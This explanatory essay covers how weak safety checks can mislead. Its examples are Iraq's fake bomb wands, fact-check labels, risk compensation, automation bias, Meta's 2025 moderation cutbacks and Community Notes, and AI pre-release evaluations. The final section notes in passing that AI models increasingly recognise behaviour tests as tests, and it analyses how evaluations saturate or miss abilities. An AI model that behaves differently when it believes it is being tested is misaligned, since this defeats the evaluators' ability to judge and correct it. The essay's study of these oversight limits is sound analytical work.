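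The harm didn't depend on the soldiers feeling reassured. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the wand often replaced physical searches of vehicles. When it did, the boot went unsearched even if the soldier doubted the wand. A guard and a driver who worked for the newspaper, both licensed to carry guns, took two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that used the wand, and nobody found the weapons.

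Nobody knows how many people died as a result. Prosecutors at McCormick's trial said that bombs aimed at two ministries had passed through checkpoints that used the wands. The judge concluded that the fraud had "in all probability materially contributed" to deaths and injuries. But thorough searches would have missed some bombs too, and soldiers could not have searched every car in Baghdad without blocking the roads.

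Britain banned exports of the wand to Iraq in January 2010, and a London court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison in 2013. Iraqi forces kept using it. ASIS International's *Detecting a Fake* (2013) suggests that the bombings hadn't discredited it partly because, after an explosion, people help the injured and look for the culprit, and may never ask why a detector missed the bomb.

In July 2016, a minibus carrying a 250-kilogram bomb reached Baghdad's Karrada district and killed almost 300 people. It would have passed through at least six checkpoints, most of them probably using the wand, a fake bomb detector, according to The New Arab's *Iraq's bogus bomb detectors finally banned after Baghdad blasts* (2016). The prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, then ordered the security forces to stop using the wand, about eight years after Iraq's big purchases began. Some checkpoints still had it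 nearly two weeks later. Removing it did not by itself bring back the searches it had replaced. At checkpoints without it, soldiers mostly waved cars through with a quick look inside, and nearly 70 vehicles with real explosives scanners had been sitting in ministry garages.

### Warning labels and the headlines without them

Fact-checkers can't read everything online, so a website that labels false stories will leave many others unlabelled. Readers may then take a missing label as a sign that a story is true. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments with Americans recruited online.

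In the first experiment, 5,271 people each rated how accurate 12 true and 12 false headlines seemed. The headlines were laid out like Facebook posts. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", while the other participants saw no labels. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. False headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without labels. In the group with labels, the labelled headlines averaged 0.187 and the unlabelled false ones 0.229. True headlines averaged 0.530 in the group without labels and 0.542 in the group with them. The gain for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the drop for labelled ones, and both were small.

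In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the label was much more obvious, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and it appeared on three quarters of the false headlines.

| Headlines | Would share, no labels shown | Would share, false headlines labelled |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% |
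| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Overall, the labels still helped. People would have shared about 21% of all false headlines, labelled or not, down from 30%. But if the two effects stayed the same size, labelling fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase the overall sharing of them. The ratings in the first experiment give a lower break-even point, about 21%.

The effects probably wouldn't stay the same size, though. The researchers told participants in the second experiment that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Sixteen of the 20 unlabelled headlines were true, so people who trusted them more were reasoning sensibly. Suppose half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers label only 5% of the false ones. An unlabelled headline then has a 51% chance of being true, and a reader who understood this would hardly trust it more. The danger is greatest when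 readers think fact-checkers examine far more headlines than they do.

Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy. In a third group, three quarters of the true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, so participants could tell that an unlabelled headline was unchecked. The extra willingness to share unlabelled headlines disappeared and slightly reversed. But fact-checkers must then spend time confirming true stories.

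Not every study finds the effect. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested the labels "Disputed" and "Rated false" and found that neither changed how accurate people thought the unlabelled headlines were. This only weakly contradicts the first experiment, because a study with fewer participants could easily miss a gain of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it does suggest that mild labels cause little false reassurance. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a paper on labels for AI-generated images, cites a study of Twitter which found that labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts. This also suggests little false reassurance, because readers who ignore labels are unlikely to draw conclusions from a missing one.

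### Do protected people take more risks?

The argument about risk compensation began with cars. From the mid-1960s, American rules required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died on the roads without the rules, and found that about as many had died with them. He argued that drivers drove more dangerously because they were better protected, so fewer people died in cars, but there were more accidents and more pedestrians were killed.

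Peltzman's method shares a weakness with Landes's study of hijacking, which is that other changes in the same years could explain the result. American states later introduced seat belt laws in different years, which allowed a better test. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared the states and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully.

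Most research on bicycle helmets also fails to find the effect. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

Some drivers do become less careful when they are better protected, however. Observers in Munich found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks than those without them, and the two groups had about the same number of accidents. Drivers can feel that anti-lock brakes let them brake later, whereas a seat belt doesn't change how a car handles. In a review, Hedlund (2000) proposed that people compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain by taking more risk, and they are free to do so.

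By those criteria, airport passengers have few ways to respond to a weak checkpoint by taking more risks. A manager under pressure to release a product meets all four criteria.

But even a little compensation could cancel out the benefit of a weak check. If seat belts halve a driver's risk of death and careless driving offsets a tenth of that benefit, the driver is still much safer. A check that stops 5% of threats has far less benefit to lose.

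### Inspectors who rarely find anything

Inspectors can also get worse at spotting threats because they rarely see one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and may stop looking too soon. In experiments, some misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the extra misses largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, but in later experiments with harder searches, more like those in luggage, many misses remained.

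Professionals make the same mistake. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found it among newly trained American airport screeners. The same year, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the patients had cancer. A covert test that shows inspectors many threats in a short time can therefore make them look more accurate than they are in ordinary work.

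Inspectors tend to miss more threats when threats are rare. This can reduce the value of layered defence, because each layer that removes threats leaves fewer for the next inspector to find. But a weak check removes very few. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon and an earlier check stops 5% of weapons, the next inspector sees 0.95 weapons per 1,000 bags instead of one, a difference nobody would notice. Rarity is therefore a poor reason to remove a weak check, even though it is a good reason to distrust inspectors' performance. Airports partly compensate for rarity by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-ray display, so that screeners see threats more often and learn at once when they miss one.

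### Trusting a machine's answer

Automated aids can reduce people's care much more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to problems. These students noticed 59% of the problems the computer failed to report, while students without a computer noticed 97% of them.

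Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

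Relying on an aid may also weaken people's own skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes might explain some of the fall.

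People can still do better with an aid, even if it makes them less careful. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual method and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The benefit of the AI outweighed any loss of care by the radiologists.

A weak check offers less help, but people may not trust it any less. Users can learn to distrust a spellchecker because they see its mistakes every day. Someone who relies on a bomb detector may go years without meeting a bomb, and someone who screens for spies may never learn that one got through. People can therefore trust a very weak check for rare threats as much as they would trust a strong one.

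### When the loss of care outweighs the catches

If we ignore deterrence, a check does more harm than good once *c* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *s*/(1 − *s*). The symbols are the same as in the earlier formula: *e* is the share of attempts that the other layers stop, and *s* is the share of the remainder that this check stops. The table shows the fall in *e* that would cancel everything the check catches.

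| Stopped by the other layers | Check stops 5% of the rest | Check stops 20% | Check stops 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 points | 12.5 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 10 points |

A check that stops half of the threats that reach it can still improve safety even if it makes people much less careful. One that stops only 5% can more easily do net harm, especially alongside good safeguards, because a small decline in those safeguards lets through more threats than the weak check catches. The ADE 651 stopped nothing, so unless it deterred bombers, using it in place of any search that worked only reduced security.

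The research suggests that an institution should worry most when a weak check replaces work people used to do themselves, or when people see its verdict before judging for themselves. The losses from automated aids, at 38 percentage points in the cockpit experiment, are far larger than most figures in the table. Seat belts, helmets and mild warning labels usually have a small or undetectable effect on how careful people are, though even a small effect could cancel the benefit of a check that catches almost nothing.

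An institution can measure the loss by planting threats that have supposedly passed the check. It would tell a random half of the later inspectors that the item had passed and tell the others nothing. The difference between the two groups' detection rates estimates *c*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, the institution would need nearly 400 trials per group. Detecting a fall of 2.6 points would take almost 6,000 per group. An agency such as the TSA, which recorded about 12,000 covert tests in a year, could barely run that many, and most institutions couldn't.

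This experiment would miss safeguards that the institution had cut beforehand. Ordinary records are better for finding those. An institution can compare its staffing, training hours and number of manual searches before and after it introduced the check, ideally alongside the same figures from similar sites that never had it. In Baghdad, an observer could have counted how many car boots soldiers opened before and after the wands arrived.

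## What happened when Meta cut back content moderation?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, withdrew some of its content moderation checks in January 2025 and kept others. It has since published figures on mistaken removals and harmful posts, which allow the kind of before-and-after comparison that nobody made in Baghdad. But Meta changed several things within a few months, just as a new American president took office, so it is hard to tell what each change did.

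### What ended and what stayed

Meta runs several checks on what people post. Software scans posts for breaches of the company's rules, users report posts, and human reviewers decide some of the cases. Meta also paid outside organisations to fact-check posts. When they rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people.

Most details in the table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and its *Community Notes PAO*, a reply to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation.

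| Part of the system | After January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fact-checking by outside organisations | Ended in the United States, continued elsewhere |
| Automatic scanning for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation | Stayed |
| Automatic scanning for lesser violations, such as bullying | Cut back, so that Meta relies more on users' reports |
| Evidence needed before removing a post | Raised, sometimes with extra layers of review |
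| Rules on hateful speech | Loosened, especially on immigration and gender |
| Limits on recommending political posts | Lifted |
| Removal of false claims likely to cause imminent physical harm or disrupt elections | Stayed |
| Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate | New, in the United States only |

Meta ended fact-checking in one country and offered Community Notes as a replacement. It narrowed its scanning everywhere, but kept scanning for bullying to hide it from teenagers.

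### Meta's reasons and the objections

Meta said it wanted more speech and fewer mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless posts that were removed, would be much lower because most posts are harmless.

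Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company was dropping its fact-checkers because they were too politically biased. Meta needed a reason other than mistaken removals because fact-checkers couldn't remove posts. The announcement included no error rate for the fact-checkers.

Two days later, the fact-checkers replied in the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). They wrote that their programme had helped protect millions of users from hoaxes and that ending it threatened nearly a decade of progress.

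In April 2025 the Oversight Board complained in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had "announced hastily" a set of changes without telling the public whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The board also asked Meta to keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking. It didn't oppose lighter moderation in general. In the same batch of rulings, it found that Meta had wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a word she used about herself, and had failed to remove a dehumanising comment about disabled people.

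### Fewer mistakes, partly from fewer removals

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75% by the summer. Meta had switched off automated systems that made too many errors and was working to improve them. It had also raised the thresholds of others.

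Some of that improvement comes from Meta removing less content, as Social Media Today pointed out. If a company halves its removals and the same share of them are wrong, it also halves its mistaken removals. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

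These numbers allow a rough estimate of what Meta gave up. If 20% of the original 35 million removals were mistakes, that is 7 million mistakes. Removals fell by 17.8 million, so even if Meta eliminated all 7 million, it also stopped making 10.8 million correct removals, or about 1.5 for each mistake avoided. If only 10% were mistakes, the ratio is about 4 to 1. The change was worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post is at least 1.5 to 4 times as bad as leaving up a post that breaks the rules. Few people would accept that tradeoff for death threats, though many would for mild insults.

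The estimate is crude. Meta's error figure covers all removals, while the 35 million covers only automatic ones. Some posts that Meta used to remove no longer break its rules, and the amount of harmful material people post may have changed.

The worldwide figures are less impressive than the American ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. About one removal in ten was still wrong, which is the low end of the error rate Meta estimated for December 2024. Meta instead emphasized that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 posts. That figure looks better mainly because it counts hundreds of billions of posts that nobody had any reason to remove.

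By mid-2026, around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Over the first half of that year, nudity and sexual content fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, which Meta attributed to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* claims that the company's newer systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If those figures hold up, repairing the scanners reduced both missed violations and wrongful removals for this material, which moving a threshold can't do.

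### Did harmful posts become more common?

Meta's main measure of harm is prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking a particular rule. Bullying on Facebook rose only slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose much more.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
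|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The reported prevalence of violent posts roughly tripled in 18 months, but a change in labelling means the earlier and later numbers aren't comparable. Meta's admissions about particular quarters are the most useful evidence. It attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and then took steps to limit the rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a fall of about a fifth in late 2025 to changes in its detection software. Prevalence rose when Meta loosened the scanning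 and fell after it adjusted the software, which is decent evidence that scanning was keeping violent posts down.

The figures show less about other harms. Prevalence counts only what breaks the current rules, so when Meta allows an insult it used to ban, the insult drops out of the count. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that even a small rise in reported prevalence could therefore hide a larger rise in harmful posts. The bullying figure also leaves out anything a reviewer would need deeper context to recognise, according to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It therefore misses a message that frightens the recipient but means nothing to a stranger.

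An average over all views also doesn't show who is harmed. Threats against a few hundred politicians could triple without noticeably changing a percentage based on everything people see on Facebook. None of Meta's prevalence figures covers false claims in general, so they can't show what happened when the American fact-checkers left.

Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. In March 2026 it said it was using AI to help with the estimates and that its next reports would reflect this. The change may improve the estimates, but it makes the 2026 figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

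### Abuse of American lawmakers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticised social media companies, published the most detailed outside study in June 2026. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives in the six months before and the six months after Meta's change, and used language models to classify them. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

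The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, as Ynetnews notes. As a share of all comments, the counts increased much less.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
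| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats per comment rose by about 66% and hateful conduct by about 71%, while bullying didn't change. The number of threats matters more to a lawmaker than the rate, but the rate is a better guide to the effect of moderation, since a busier page attracts more abuse even if moderation stays the same. Meta can't attribute the extra comments entirely to outside events, because it had also started recommending more political posts.

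The researchers estimated that their classification was about 79% accurate. If that means a fifth of the flagged comments weren't abusive, the counts are too high in both periods, though abuse could still have grown. Many of the comments the group highlighted reportedly disappeared shortly before it published. If Meta removed them, it presumably thought they broke even the looser rules, which would mean the scanners had missed them.

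Politics is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The first period covered the end of a presidential campaign and the second the first months of Donald Trump's new term, and people may simply have been angrier. *How Meta's new Content Moderation Policies affect Gender-based Violence* dates a rise in toxic language to mid-December 2024, about three weeks before Meta's announcement. Toxicity then settled at 30 to 40% above its November level. Comparing only November with February would attribute the whole increase to Meta, even though the rise began before the announcement.

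Meta questioned the campaign group's conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both could be right, because the group studied comments aimed at 100 politicians and Meta measured what all users viewed. The increase in threats per comment is large enough to suggest that less scanning did some harm, but nobody can say how much of the 66% the reduced scanning explains.

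### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes began on Twitter, now X, and Meta built its version from X's published code. Volunteers write a note, with a link to a source, on a post they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful. The note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wojcik and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name. In its basic form, the algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

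Predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The algorithm's only input is the ratings, so it estimates these values by finding the ones that best reproduce them. X normally publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40. Meta hasn't disclosed its threshold.

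In a simplified example, a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, μ and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.3, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. All 90 raters on one side like a note, and all 10 on the other dislike it. The note has 90% approval, but the best fit gives it a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.2, so it stays hidden. Three quarters of each side like a second note. It has 75% approval, but the best fit gives it a slant of zero and a helpfulness of 0.45, so it appears.

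This makes it hard for one side to attach notes to everything it dislikes. But the algorithm measures agreement rather than truth, so an accurate note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) cites a study of X which found that 74% of misleading posts with a proposed accurate note never displayed it. Other research found that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress a helpful note.

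The volunteers can also add notes to opinions and politicians' speech, which Meta exempted from fact-checking. The board cites evidence that people understand notes better than generic warning labels and see them as more legitimate.

### Few notes, and most of them late

Meta reported in September 2025 that it published only about 6% of the notes volunteers wrote. X published 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another study put the average at 65.7 hours after the original post. The delays are worst in a crisis. Five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Britain published 1,060 posts at the height of the violence, and only one of them received a note.

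A year and a half after the American launch, Meta had published more than 50,000 notes. Stephan Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, compares this with the 49.3 million posts that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) says the gap most likely exists because Meta's software could label every post that matched a claim fact-checkers had rejected, while volunteers must write and approve a separate note for each copy.

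Meta claims the opposite, that it now adds twice as many notes each day as it used to add fact-checks in the United States. It publishes about 240 notes a day, which would imply about 120 fact-checks. Europe had about 135,000 fact-check labels a day. The United States is very unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many, so Meta is almost certainly leaving automatically copied labels out of its fact-check count.

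A fairer test is whether notes reach the posts that fact-checkers would have caught. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of the debunked posts on X. Judged against AFP's fact-checks, Community Notes on Instagram missed 97% of the posts it should have caught. Meta replied that its programme is younger than X's and needs time.

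For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter concerned American politics, though the volunteers may just be interested in other posts. Some notes corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. A count of notes therefore overstates the number of corrections.

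Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note on X cut later reposts by about 46%. But reposts over a post's whole life fell by less than 12%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) studied X's introduction of the programme as a whole and found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes came too late.

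If notes on Instagram worked as well as those on X, and if posts with and without notes were equally popular, putting notes on 3% of debunked posts would reduce total reposts of debunked posts by less than 0.4%. Attaching those notes instantly would increase the reduction to only about 1.4%. Matching X's coverage and speed would increase it to about 2.5%. Meta therefore has more to gain at first from wider coverage than from faster notes. Because so few posts have notes, readers have little reason to treat a missing note as approval, though some may.

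A fact-checker's "false" rating reduced a post's reach and could count against an account that kept sharing falsehoods. The notes that replaced these ratings do neither, so they may do less to deter people from posting false claims.

Community Notes may also get worse as fact-checking shrinks. Professional fact-checkers are among the sources that notes on X cite most often, so a platform that stops funding them leaves its volunteers with less evidence. The two systems could have worked together, as the European fact-checking network EFCSN (2026) and many of the experts who advised the board wanted.

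### Where people go after a ban

Strict moderation can drive people to other sites, so looser moderation might bring some of them back. The best evidence on this movement comes from Reddit, which consists of thousands of separate forums and has sometimes banned entire forums.

In 2015 Reddit closed a forum for mocking fat people and another for racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined more than 100 million posts and comments. Many of the forums' users left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful. The bans worked for Reddit, but the study didn't measure what the users who left did on other sites.

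*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other consisted of "incels", men who resent being unable to find a partner. After the move, both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers, although the users who moved posted more often. The Trump supporters' language also became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation, but there was no such clear change among the incels.

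Whether the move reduced harm depends on which harm matters most. If a community posts half as much but the toxic share rises from 20% to 30%, it still produces a quarter fewer toxic posts, and fewer newcomers read them. But someone worried about violence might care more about a few people becoming radical than about the total number of toxic posts.

Averages can hide users who become much more toxic. In 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities at once. *The Great Ban* (Cima et al., 2024) found that 15.6% of the affected users left, and that those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average. But the toxicity of about 5% of users rose by more than 70%.

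Closing a site that is already on the fringe may achieve less. Parler, a network popular with the American right, went offline in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tracked its users through browsing records and found that their total activity on fringe networks did not fall, because they spent more time on similar sites. Parler's users had close substitutes, whereas a community that leaves Reddit loses a large audience and the newcomers who come across it by chance.

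These studies measured the effects of stricter moderation, and loosening it may not have the opposite effects. If some people brought their abuse back to Facebook in 2025, the rise there overstates the rise across the internet. Their return could still do harm, because a threat on a lawmaker's own page reaches the lawmaker and thousands of constituents, who may never see the same words on an obscure forum.

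### Several changes at once

Meta loosened its rules, its scanning and its limits on political posts at about the same time, and it ended American fact-checking within three months. Any of these steps, or the change of president, could have increased the abuse lawmakers received. Meta could have separated the effects by leaving one part of the old system running for a random share of posts or users, but it has published no such comparison. The published evidence therefore doesn't prove that the scanning Meta gave up was useless, even if prevalence stayed mostly stable as the company claims, or that Meta's changes caused most of the abuse its critics found.

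Some of the changes are easier to undo than others. Meta can quickly restore a scanner's old threshold, and it adjusted its detection of violent content within a year. Reviving fact-checking organisations that had lost their funding and dismissed their staff would be harder. That was a good reason to be slower to end fact-checking than to change the software.

Meta is being more careful in Latin America. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. The public can't see the notes yet and fact-checkers are still working, so Meta can compare how volunteers and professionals handle the same posts before it gives up either. The Oversight Board urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). But Mündges points out that, in its announcement, Meta set no target for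 how many false claims the notes should cover or how quickly they should appear, and didn't say what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

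## When do AI evaluations stop informing a release decision?

An AI company that tests a new model before release needs to know what score would make it delay the release or add safeguards. If no score the model could plausibly get would change the plan, the test has stopped informing the decision, however carefully the company runs it. Many tests of dangerous abilities have reached that point because new models pass them. The problem with tests of how models behave is instead that models increasingly recognise them as tests.

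### How a low score supports a claim of safety

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do. It would be unsafe to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon by letting someone try, so developers test it on easier tasks that a weapon-maker would also need help with. If the model can't do those, it probably can't help build the weapon either.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "rule-out" evaluation. Most of the tests for catastrophic risk in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 are of this kind. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.) If a model passes a rule-out test, the test can no longer rule out the danger, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. "Rule-in" evaluations are harder, and a model that does well on one may well have the dangerous ability.

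The argument depends on the model having done as well on the test as it could. Anthropic therefore tests versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, gives them tools, and uses the highest score any version achieves. Testers can still miss an ability. On one research task, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as with Anthropic's standard one.

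An example with invented numbers shows how saturation affects this argument. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being able to give serious help to someone making a weapon, and 98% of models with that ability would pass an easier test.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 71% |
| 50% | 1% | 33% |
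| 95% | 9% | 21% |

In this kind of test, a high score is the alarm. If few harmless models score high, a high score is a real warning and a low score is very reassuring. As the test saturates, nearly all harmless models score high too, and the false alarm rate approaches 100%. Almost every model then gets a high score, which barely changes the estimated risk. The miss rate stays at 2% throughout, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem.

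### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" in a February post announcing a rewritten safety policy. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon.

Anthropic supported a long wet-lab trial, in which people do practical work in a real laboratory, to get better evidence. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic published system cards for four new models between 24 July and 9 November 2026, so the results of even a three-month trial could apply to a model several versions old.

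An old trial can still be useful if it found a risk. If an earlier model gave novices substantial help in the laboratory, a more capable one without new safeguards probably would too. But a more capable model might help novices even if the earlier one didn't, so a reassuring old result doesn't give a company the evidence it needs to release the new model without stronger safeguards.

The Opus 4.6 card shows what was left once the quick tests had lost their value.

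| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of multi-step virology tasks | Below 0.50 rules out the lower danger level, above 0.80 counts towards ruling it in | 0.79 and 0.90 |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average for human experts | 48.3% |
| Experts planning new kinds of biology with the model's help | A significant gain, with some plans fully succeeding | About double the control group's score, but no plan that experts broadly judged likely to succeed |
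| Experts writing a protocol for a difficult virus with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 |

The first two tests assess whether a model could help people with basic technical training. Anthropic had applied the safeguards for that level to relevant models since May 2025, so a high score no longer required new safeguards. The next level covers models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic's automated tests for that level were largely saturated, so the company relied on the two trials with human experts and on red-teaming, in which biodefence specialists probed what the model could contribute.

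Human trials leave more room for scores to improve, but they are harder to repeat under the same conditions. In the virus protocol trial, groups averaged 8.4 critical failures in two days with Opus 4, 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the models. Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions might explain some of it.

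Anthropic had also made the danger threshold harder to reach. After consulting experts, it had lowered the number of critical failures it treated as an important signal from fewer than 4.5 to fewer than 1.8. No model had reached even the old threshold, so the change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6. But a company that can move a threshold after seeing earlier results has more freedom to reach the answer it wants.

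### The Opus 4.6 staff survey

Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts worked. By that rule, a model that succeeded on one attempt in ten would have a 96% chance of solving a challenge. The score therefore doesn't show that the model was reliable, though a real attacker could also try 30 times.

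Anthropic concluded that its model had saturated all its cyber tests and that the tests could no longer track progress. That conclusion seems too strong for the CyberGym test, where the model scored 66%. No cyber score could have blocked the release, because Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber risk.

The policy did set a threshold for research, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The worry is that such a model could speed up AI development faster than people can manage it. Low enough scores on Anthropic's tests would have ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoffs. The company therefore relied mainly on general impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 staff. None thought that, with the scaffolds available then or soon, it could fully replace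 an entry-level researcher or engineer, though some thought it might already come close with a sufficiently powerful scaffold.

Even if the sixteen were a random sample, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have thought the opposite without any of them being in it. Asking 160 people wouldn't have solved the main problem, because they would all have used the model in the same company with the same tools and could all have made the same mistake.

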